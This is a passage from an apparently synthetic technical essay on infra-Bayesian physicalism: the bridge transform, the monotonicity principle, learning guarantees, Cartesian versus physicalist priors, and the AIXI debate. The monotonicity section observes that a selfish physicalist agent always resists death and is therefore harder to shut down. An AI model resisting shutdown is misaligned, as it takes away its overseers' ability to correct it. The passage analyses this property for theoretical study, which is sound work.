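Here L(y, α) is the loss when y is the true computational universe and α is what the physical world does not rule out. The maximum is over those assignments θ in the agent's overall belief that give weight only to pairs consistent with the policy π. The agent chooses the policy for which this maximum is lowest.

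To form its overall belief, the agent applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis separately, drops the physical states, and then averages the results according to its prior. The order matters. Suppose the world runs the program under two hypotheses, but the lamp shows the program's output under one and the opposite under the other. If the agent averaged the hypotheses first, the lamp would be lit half the time whatever the output, and the program would seem to have no effect.

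The loss depends on programs, not directly on physical objects. Kosoy and Appel define a selfish agent's loss in terms of the histories on which the world runs G. An agent that wants diamonds has to care about computations that simulate a theory of physics in which "diamond" is defined. As Kosoy confirmed to Filan, such an agent doesn't distinguish between a thing and a simulation of it. It also can't prefer a quantum world that simulates a classical one to a classical world that simulates a quantum one.

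### What physicalism does about the Cartesian errors

Kosoy and Appel argue, but don't prove, that physicalist hypotheses need no bridge rules, so they avoid the extra length and should let the agent learn faster. A hypothesis still has to specify how the physical world depends on G. A gate-by-gate simulation of a robot's processor doesn't specify that the gates compute G, so something else has to establish this. Filan asked Kosoy whether the connection between programs and physics is automatic. She answered that the agent starts with a prior over all possible connections and narrows them down with evidence.

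Whether this saves any bits depends on the prior, and Kosoy and Appel left defining a simplicity prior for such hypotheses to later work. Kosoy thinks one wouldn't be hard to build, and suggests adapting Solomonoff's construction to machines with an oracle, whose unknown answers would supply the Knightian uncertainty. The claim about bridge rules is plausible but unquantified until someone chooses a prior and compares the lengths.

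The same gap affects their answer to the case of the towel over the camera. Any prior that favours simple physics should penalise a law that singles out one camera, but the size of the penalty depends on the prior.

The definitions imply that, all else equal, a theory has more influence on the agent's choice if it makes the agent more likely to exist. A physicalist hypothesis can describe a world with no copy of the agent, one copy or several. If there is no copy, every policy has the same loss, so the hypothesis has no effect on the agent's choice. Suppose two theories are equally likely, and the world produces the agent with probability 1/2 under the first and 1/1,000 under the second. If a good policy lowers the loss by 0.4 wherever the agent exists, it lowers the expected loss by 0.2 under the first theory and by 0.0004 under the second. The first theory therefore has 500 times as much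 influence, which is the same factor that an ordinary update on the agent's existence would give.

Hypotheses with very many copies usually lose influence too. If the world runs G on every possible history, every history occurs whatever the agent does, so no policy makes much difference. Kosoy and Appel mention an exception, which they consider contrived, for losses that depend only on the agent's actions, not its observations.

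The more modest claim about simulations, that Mu's hypothesis would be possible but not overwhelmingly likely, depends on the same uncounted bits as the claim about bridge rules. If it holds, Kappa could protect itself by acting only when its plausible hypotheses agree. Kosoy also has an unproven conjecture that physicalist agents in the same universe would come to agree, because none of them starts from a prior built around its own viewpoint.

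Kosoy and Appel's proofs are mostly about the bridge transform. They prove that it exists for every hypothesis, that it leaves the original belief about programs and physics unchanged, and that more detailed physics and more precise beliefs never make it less informative. They also show that it gives the expected answers for a world that really has a Cartesian boundary. These results are good reasons to think that their definition of "running a program" is sensible, but they don't show that an agent built on it would learn well.

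### The monotonicity principle

The bridge transform never rules out that a program is running, so if the agent would prefer some program not to run, the worst case is always that the program runs, whatever the agent does. The preference therefore can't affect the agent's choices. Kosoy and Appel show that the agent acts as if running more programs could never increase its loss. They call this the monotonicity principle.

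For example, suppose a selfish agent can have only two experiences, a red room and a green room. It hates the red room so much that it would rather not exist.

| Experiences the world runs | Loss the designers wrote down | Loss the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Red room only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Green room only | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.2 |

When the visible world runs neither experience, some hidden part of it might still run the red room. The agent therefore counts a loss of 0.9, so it has no reason to prefer not existing. In a larger-scale example Kosoy gave Filan, a physicalist agent can't rule out that layers of physics beneath quantum fields contain suffering people.

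Kosoy and Appel define a selfish agent's loss as the lowest loss among its copies. If a copy dies early, its loss is that of the worst way its life could have continued. For example, if one copy ends with a loss of 0.2 and another with 0.9, the agent's loss is 0.2. If its only copy dies at step 3, and the possible continuations have losses between 0.1 and 1, the agent's loss is 1. Death is therefore the worst possible outcome, and an extra copy never increases the agent's loss. For an agent that cares about the whole world, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything that matters to it. AIXI's response to death depended on whether its rewards were positive or negative, but a selfish physicalist agent always resists death. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get such an agent to shut down.

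People can easily imagine lives or worlds that they consider worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel offered four responses, roughly in order of plausibility:

- Perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but humans aren't perfect physicalists. Describing human preferences may require a theory of Cartesian agents in a physicalist world, perhaps with an extra rule for which of several copies a person will experience being.
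- The formalism is wrong somewhere.
- No agent has died before, so it can never be sure what follows. If it gives some probability to an afterlife, death ranks above the worst outcome, and what looks like a wish not to exist could be a prior that gives little weight to real death.
- The principle is correct, and people should accept its consequences.

The third response explains less than it seems to, because it allows an agent to prefer death to a terrible life only if the agent hopes for something better afterwards. People who say that a life is worse than nothing usually mean that it is worse than not existing.

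Kosoy and Appel also asked how much damage the principle would do if an AI adopted a person's losses in this form. They expected little damage in most situations, because the AI would go wrong mainly when every alternative to total destruction was even worse. They thought a more realistic danger was that an AI serving several people might create a separate world for each, and ignore that Alice's world contains atrocities against Bob.

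### A version without the principle

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the principle by changing the bridge transform. The "conservative" version keeps only the original transform's maximal assignments, those whose sets α can't be made any larger. In these assignments, the world runs as little as the hypothesis allows. The conservative version then adds whatever the definition needs to remain consistent. If the lamp behaves identically for both outputs, the original transform doesn't determine whether the program runs, but the conservative transform implies that it doesn't.

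The agent in the table can now act on the losses its designers wrote down, and a selfish agent with several copies no longer has to care only about the best-off copy. An agent can also want a program that simulates suffering not to run. It could still roughly estimate the program's output, since a rough estimate doesn't count as running it.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* proves that the conservative transform always produces a consistent belief about which programs run, and that it can produce every such belief. But unlike the original transform, it allows a more precise hypothesis to add possibilities. For example, suppose a world has only one physical state and a program outputs 1 or 2. If the agent knows nothing about the output, the conservative transform implies that the program isn't running. If the agent becomes certain that the output is 1, the transform implies that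 the program is running, which it had previously ruled out.

Kosoy and Appel had considered a very similar repair in 2021. They called it a cheap way out and expected the loss of this guarantee to damage the agent's ability to learn. The later work allows a much wider range of preferences, but whether agents with those preferences can learn remains open.

The change may also affect the framework's most ambitious application, quantum mechanics. Kosoy and Appel assumed classical physics in their examples and left the quantum case as an open problem. Quantum theory gives probabilities for each measurable quantity, but no joint probabilities for quantities that cannot be measured together. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* treats the correlations between such quantities as Knightian uncertainty, and uses the bridge transform to find which copies of the agent exist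 after a measurement.

In 2022, Kosoy expected only one copy of the agent to exist, except in bizarre experiments the agent performs on itself. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* reports that some of the claims it examined are false, and describes the result as a form of the many-worlds interpretation. Several copies can exist after seeing different results, although the world need not run all of them. Kosoy's explanation on AXRP relied on the monotonicity principle, under which the worst case is the one with the fewest computations, so someone needs to check whether the result holds without it.

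### No ideal agent and no learning guarantee

AIXI gives Cartesian theory a single agent to argue about, but physicalism has no equivalent. Kosoy and Appel measure how well an agent's program G performs by the proportion of random policies that would do at least as well:

g = −log₂ Pr[L(π) ≤ L(G's own policy)], for a policy π drawn at random from a baseline distribution.

If one random policy in 1,024 does as well as the agent, its score g is 10. An ideal agent would have an infinite score, but the score is undefined for an incomputable agent such as AIXI, because a physicalist agent locates itself through its source code and AIXI has none. Kosoy and Appel expect that computable agents can reach any finite score. Such an agent would obtain its own code by quining, then search by brute force for a near-optimal policy. They thought a proof should be possible once they had extended the framework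 beyond a fixed, finite time horizon.

A more serious gap is the lack of regret bounds for physicalist agents. Kosoy told Filan that the simplest bound she expected to be provable applies when the agent can run an experiment that reveals which universe it is in, without losing anything by running it. The agent should then do as well as if it had known from the start. In 2025, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* still described the lack of a connection to learning theory as the biggest gap in the framework. Nobody had yet settled what regret should mean for a physicalist agent.

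Part of the difficulty is that no agent can safely learn everything about the physical world, because some experiments are fatal. Learning what programs output is more promising, because an agent with enough computing power can run them, as long as it can ignore the side effects of doing so. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* adds that formal guarantees would also require assumptions such as an uncorrupted memory. A physicalist agent can easily represent damage to its hardware, since that hardware is just another part of its world, but it can't recover from every kind of damage.

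### Whether it is objective which programs run

The framework is supposed to avoid giving any observer a special position. Yet the bridge transform uses a hypothesis to calculate which programs are running, and that hypothesis partly reflects what the agent happens to know.

Suppose an agent has worked out the thousandth digit of π. Every computational universe that its hypotheses still allow contains the correct digit, so every set α fixes the digit too, even under a hypothesis that the universe contains only dust. An agent that doesn't know the digit would conclude that the dust doesn't determine it. Kosoy and Appel prove more generally that any fact a hypothesis asserts about programs counts as settled by the physical world.

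Kosoy and Appel suggest that the disagreement may be only apparent. The agent is part of the physical universe, so once it has learned the digit, its memory holds a physical record of it. Another agent that knows this, and knows that the first one reasons as a physicalist, must agree that their universe has settled the digit. They hope to turn this into a formal result about agreement.

The suggestion works for a universe that contains the agent, but the universe of dust contains no such memory. A selfish agent can ignore the difference because it ignores universes in which it doesn't exist. But an agent that cares about other computations might treat the dust as having run a program the agent values, merely because the agent already knows what the program outputs. Anyone defending the conjecture that physicalist agents agree would have to exclude cases like this, or at least show that they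 never affect what the agents do.

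## Whether a Cartesian learner can reach the physicalist view, and how to analyse one

In Bensinger's dialogue, Xia defends AIXI by arguing that its hypothesis class already includes every program that reasons like a physicalist, so AIXI needs more experience rather than a new formalism.

The bound on AIXI's surprise makes this argument precise. A prior over many environments is itself an environment, because the mixture assigns a probability to every sequence of percepts for any given actions. So if the shortest program for a computable prior ζ is K(ζ) bits long, AIXI's total surprise is at most K(ζ) bits more than that of an agent that started with ζ. Theorists call this property universality. The objection succeeds if some ζ captures physicalism and K(ζ) is small enough.

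### Physicalism as one more environment

Kosoy and Appel agree that physicalism can be expressed as a Cartesian prior if the agent is selfish, meaning that its losses depend only on its own experiences. This doesn't work for other agents, because a Cartesian loss is a function of actions and observations. As Kosoy told Filan, such a loss can't include paperclips the agent never sees.

The program for this prior starts from physicalist hypotheses. It treats the actions on its input tape as the outputs of the agent's program G and uses the bridge transform to find the histories in which the world runs G with those outputs. It then writes the next percept of such a history to the output tape. AIXI works with single probability distributions, so the program must also reduce any Knightian uncertainty to one distribution.

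The program has to contain G to look for it. If a hypothesis predicts several copies with different experiences, the program also needs the agent's loss function. AIXI is incomputable and has no source code to insert, so the objection can only apply to computable approximations of it. If G takes 10,000 bits and the remaining instructions take 500, the physicalist prior has a weight of 2^(−10,500), or about 1 in 10^3,161.

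Kosoy and Appel argue that G must be long if the agent is highly intelligent. They rely on a definition that Kosoy had proposed earlier. Relative to the universal prior and a utility function U, an agent has intelligence g if every program that does at least as well takes at least K(U) + g bits. The agent's own program does as well as itself, so

g ≤ K(G) − K(U).

An agent with 10,000 bits of intelligence therefore has at least 10,000 bits of source code. Kosoy and Appel conclude that highly intelligent Cartesian agents give physicalism a small prior probability and need a lot of data to learn it.

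This measure of intelligence, g, differs from ordinary capability. A program that tests every environment up to an enormous length, for an enormous number of steps, might be only 2,000 bits long, because some enormous numbers have short descriptions. Its g would be below 2,000 however much reward it earned. With unlimited computing power, a very capable agent could therefore have short code and give physicalism far more weight than the argument suggests.

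There may also be a shorter way to specify G. A program that simulates the physical world already contains the robot's memory, where the code is stored, so it could copy the code from its address there instead of spelling it out. But the address is part of a bridge rule, so this program identifies the agent by its location before it looks for other places where the same code runs. It would still be a physicalist hypothesis about one world, and its description would be roughly as long as that of an ordinary Cartesian one.

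### Whether a small prior means slow learning

The bounded-error objection applies here as it did to bridge rules, because a penalty of 10,500 bits is only about 1.3 kilobytes of surprise.

How long the learning takes depends on how often the physicalist hypothesis predicts better than its rivals. Suppose both it and an ordinary Cartesian hypothesis contain 1,000 bits of physics. The Cartesian one adds a 2,000-bit bridge rule, for a total of 3,000 bits, while the physicalist one adds G and the other instructions, for a total of 11,500. The Cartesian hypothesis therefore starts 8,500 bits ahead. If the physicalist hypothesis gains d bits per step on average, it catches up after 8,500/d steps, which is 8,500 steps if d is 1 and 8.5 million if d is 0.001.

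On most days d would be close to zero. Both hypotheses contain the same physics and point to the same camera, so they predict the same images. Their predictions differ for rare events, such as a first encounter with another copy of the agent, and for actions the agent never takes. If they differ only about actions never taken, d is exactly zero and the lead never shrinks. Even a lead of 20 bits would last forever if no percept ever counted against it, so the small prior matters only because the evidence is scarce.

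For agents with limited computing power, Kosoy and Appel accept that intelligent agents may have short code, but they expect that a similar penalty might come from the size of the environment's state space, since the translated program must track a whole physical world. The size of this penalty depends on how the prior penalizes memory use. If an environment needs an extra megabyte, a prior that penalizes each bit of memory by one bit reduces the environment's weight by 8 million bits, while a prior with a logarithmic penalty reduces it by 23 bits.

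Running time could matter too, because nobody knows how hard the bridge transform is to compute. With only five programs that each output one bit, there are 32 computational universes and 32^32 = 2^160 functions that map universes to universes. The transform's definition imposes a condition for each of these functions. There may be shortcuts, but a learner that limits its hypotheses' running time could exclude physicalism for this reason alone. Kosoy and Appel list comparing Cartesian and physicalist agents with bounded priors as an open problem.

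### From a Cartesian environment to a physicalist hypothesis

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* also translates in the other direction, to check that the framework gives the usual answers when an agent really is separate from its environment.

If an agent outputs a bit, observes a bit, and outputs another bit, its program G has five possible inputs: the empty history and the four combinations of a first action and an observation. If the agent considers no other programs, a computational universe is just one of 32 policies. The "physical states" are the complete exchanges of two actions and one observation. The translated hypothesis has complete Knightian uncertainty about the policy, and for each policy it gives every exchange the same probability as the original environment does.

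In the Echo environment, suppose the agent outputs 1, observes 1 and then outputs 0. This exchange shows what G does on two of its five inputs, the empty history and the history "output 1, observed 1". Eight of the 32 policies would have produced this exchange. The bridge transform allows the set α to contain those eight policies and no others, so the world certainly ran G on those two histories but need not have run it on the other three.

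Kosoy and Appel prove that the translation works this way in general, and that every policy keeps the loss it had in the original environment. They extend the result to agents with a computer for running other programs. The environment may depend on what those programs output, but the agent's beliefs about them must not depend on its own policy.

An agent that can simulate itself violates this condition. Suppose it spends its life in a dull room, with a loss of 0.6, and uses its computer to run G on the complete inputs of a pleasant life, with a loss of 0.1. A Cartesian agent's loss is still 0.6, because it has only watched a computer in a dull room. If a selfish agent's loss is that of its best-off copy, the physicalist agent's loss falls to 0.1, because the world has run G on both lives. The two frameworks would therefore recommend different uses of the computer.

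The losses can also differ if something in the environment simulates the agent to predict what it would do in a situation that never arises. A selfish physicalist agent may count the loss from that simulated situation as its own. Kosoy and Appel expect that non-selfish losses could avoid this.

This translation also requires the agent's source code, because the hypothesis has to identify the programs whose outputs enter the environment. An intelligent physicalist agent therefore assigns a low prior to being separate from the world, just as an intelligent Cartesian agent assigns a low prior to being part of it. The physicalist's low prior seems less harmful for a real machine, which will rarely need to discover that it is outside the physical universe.

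### Giving the prior the agent's source code

Since both translations are long only because they contain G, Kosoy and Appel suggest measuring description complexity relative to G. The length of a hypothesis is then the length of the shortest program that specifies it when given G as input. This changes the totals in the example above as follows.

| | Universal prior | Prior relative to G |
|---|---|---|
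| Physics with an ordinary bridge rule | 3,000 bits | 3,000 bits |
| Physics with a search for G | 11,500 bits | 1,500 bits |
| Odds on the search for G | 2^8,500 to 1 against | 2^1,500 to 1 in favour |

The definition is circular because the agent's program includes the prior, and the prior is defined in terms of that program. Kosoy and Appel think quining can probably resolve this. Resolving it would make the two views roughly equivalent for selfish agents, and might let Cartesian algorithms do physicalist reasoning.

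They add that the analysis would still require physicalism. The 500 bits in the table include a test for whether a world runs G. The prior doesn't supply that test, so someone has to define it, and the bridge transform is one way to do so.

The proposal also seems to weaken one of physicalism's advantages. Kosoy and Appel's answer to the towel over the camera was that specifying an exception for a black image would take about as many bits as specifying G. If G is already given, the condition "the world runs G on a black image" takes only a few bits, and the problem returns. A prior relative to G helps the agent find itself in the world, but it also shortens hypotheses that give the agent a special role in how the world works.

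### Two robots on one fuse

A Cartesian learner's percepts alone don't determine how well it will do in a physical world, whatever its prior. Suppose two robots are in separate rooms, each with a heater that has settings 0, 1 and 2. Both heaters and both processors are on one fuse, which blows if the settings add up to 4. Each robot's reward is half its own setting, or 0 if the fuse blows. Neither can see the other room.

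For 100 steps, the designers flip a coin to choose between settings 0 and 1, and send the same choice to both robots. The robots then choose for themselves for one last step. Both processors run the same deterministic Cartesian learner and have received the same percepts, so the robots will make the same choice. Each earns 0.5 if both choose 1, but if both choose 2, the fuse blows and they earn nothing.

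An analysis has to start from this complete description, including the fact that the learner's computation happens in two places. It can then compare that description with the hypotheses available to the learner. Three candidates are below, with invented lengths.

| Hypothesis | Extra length | Bits lost on the 100 steps | Reward for choosing 1 | Reward for choosing 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone heater: the reward is half the setting | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
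| Matched heaters: a second heater on the same fuse copies this one | 200 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unread outputs: a simulated building produces the reward | 500 | 100 | Same for both | Same for both |

The last hypothesis resembles Christiano's Model 2. It ignores the input tape, so it can't predict the coin flips better than chance and loses a bit on each. The other two predict every reward in the history perfectly but make different predictions about setting 2, which nobody has tried. The lone-heater hypothesis has 2^200 times the weight of the matched-heaters hypothesis, so both robots choose 2, and the fuse blows after a single wrong prediction.

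The learner's class contained a hypothesis, "matched heaters", that would have prevented its error. The hypothesis is physically false, because no signal passes from one robot to the other. But it correctly predicts the result of every choice the learner could make, because a copy's choice changes whenever the learner's does.

The learner could acquire this useful false belief if it could see the other dial and the fuse box, because every good hypothesis would then have to describe them. A hypothesis in which the other dial moves at random would lose one bit at each training step, while a hypothesis in which that dial copies the learner's action would lose none. After 100 steps the copying hypothesis would be 100 bits ahead, enough to make the learner choose 1 unless the copying rule was very long.

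A more accurate physical model could do worse, for example if it includes the second robot's processor but treats that robot's choice as independent of the learner's own. If the model predicts that the second robot will choose 1, the learner does best to choose 2, and the second robot, being its copy, also chooses 2. If the model predicts 2, both choose 1. Acting on either prediction makes it false, so no model of this form can be right if the learner acts on it.

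The fuse can affect the learner without going through its percepts, by cutting the processor's power. In this example that makes no difference, because the learner can treat a dead processor as a reward of 0. The power cut would matter if long computations also drew enough current to blow the fuse. A deterministic learner's running time depends only on its history, so an environment program could predict the current in principle. But the program might have to run the learner, and a learner that limits its programs' running time can't consider such a program. The analysis would then have to establish whether a faster approximation, such as "the current rises as the history gets longer", predicts the danger in time.

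Finally, suppose a thermostat fixed at 1 replaces the second robot. If the first robot can't see the other room, it receives the same percepts as before and again chooses 2, but now earns 1. The number of copies has changed the value of the choice but not the learner's beliefs. This is compatible with Kosoy's view that identical copies shouldn't make a hypothesis more probable, because the second copy affects the value of the choice through the current it draws.

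A physicalist agent might also blow the fuse if it couldn't see the other room, since it would have little reason to expect a second robot there. With evidence that the other processor ran G on the same history, it would suppose that both robots choose 2 and decide against blowing the fuse. It wouldn't need 100 matching coin flips to learn this.

### Whether to build on AIXI

Wyeth argues that the philosophical problems with AIXI are overstated, and that theories of embedded agency should build on it. Leaving aside limits on computing power, he expects fairly small modifications, such as hardened AIXI, to work in practice if engineers guide the agent early on.

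Wyeth also thinks AIXI's critics ask for a lot, because a full theory of embedded agency would explain how to make the best use of a particular physical machine, which would nearly be a design for superintelligence. He prefers to ask how an embedded agent with unlimited computing power should act. Some problems, such as interference with the agent's actions, don't seem to depend on computational limits.

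He acknowledges that this question may have no definite answer. An agent inside a computationally limited universe must be limited too, so a theory of unlimited embedded agents risks being a "theory of nothing". One could study what happens as computing power grows, but the result might depend on whether the agent's power grows faster than its environment's.

Wyeth has also given up on using the theory of AIXI to study bounded rationality directly. AIXI would never need a calculator or a notepad. He tried to imagine a version of AIXI that sends a few bits of advice to a weaker reasoner, but concluded that AIXI's computing power left little of interest to study. He still thinks that approximations of AIXI could be informative. For bounded agents, he finds infra-Bayesianism more promising the more he looks into it, because it aims for algorithms with provable guarantees. He worries that a superintelligence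 might have found better algorithms than the theorists did, so their theory wouldn't describe it.

Kosoy's position is more compatible with this programme than the dispute suggests. She told Filan that physicalism is "similar to having a better prior", though not exactly that. She thinks researchers can begin to study agents that read each other's source code or build smarter successors by using toy environments, without physicalism. They need physicalism for questions about the prior itself, such as those involving bridge rules, anthropic reasoning and influence between universes. In the two-robot case, ordinary Cartesian theory is enough to work out what the learner does with its three hypotheses, while physicalism bears on whether the prior should have put the right one 200 bits behind.

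Both sides also use the same test. Wyeth wants an embedded agent to converge to AIXI when it actually is separate from its environment, and Kosoy and Appel want their losses to match the Cartesian ones in that case. Kosoy and Appel proved their result under the conditions above, but the proof is about how the agent evaluates policies and doesn't show that the agent would learn it was separate. Wyeth's theorem was about what the agent would end up doing, which is closer to what a designer needs to know, but that is the theorem he marked as broken.

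They differ more sharply over what kind of mind advanced agents will have. In a later comment on *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy called the framework her best guess about the type of mind to which all sufficiently advanced minds eventually converge. If that is right, and Cartesian agents learn physicalism as slowly as she and Appel argue, such agents would probably have to become physicalists by rewriting themselves. They would judge the new version using their Cartesian prior, and nobody has shown that they would choose it.
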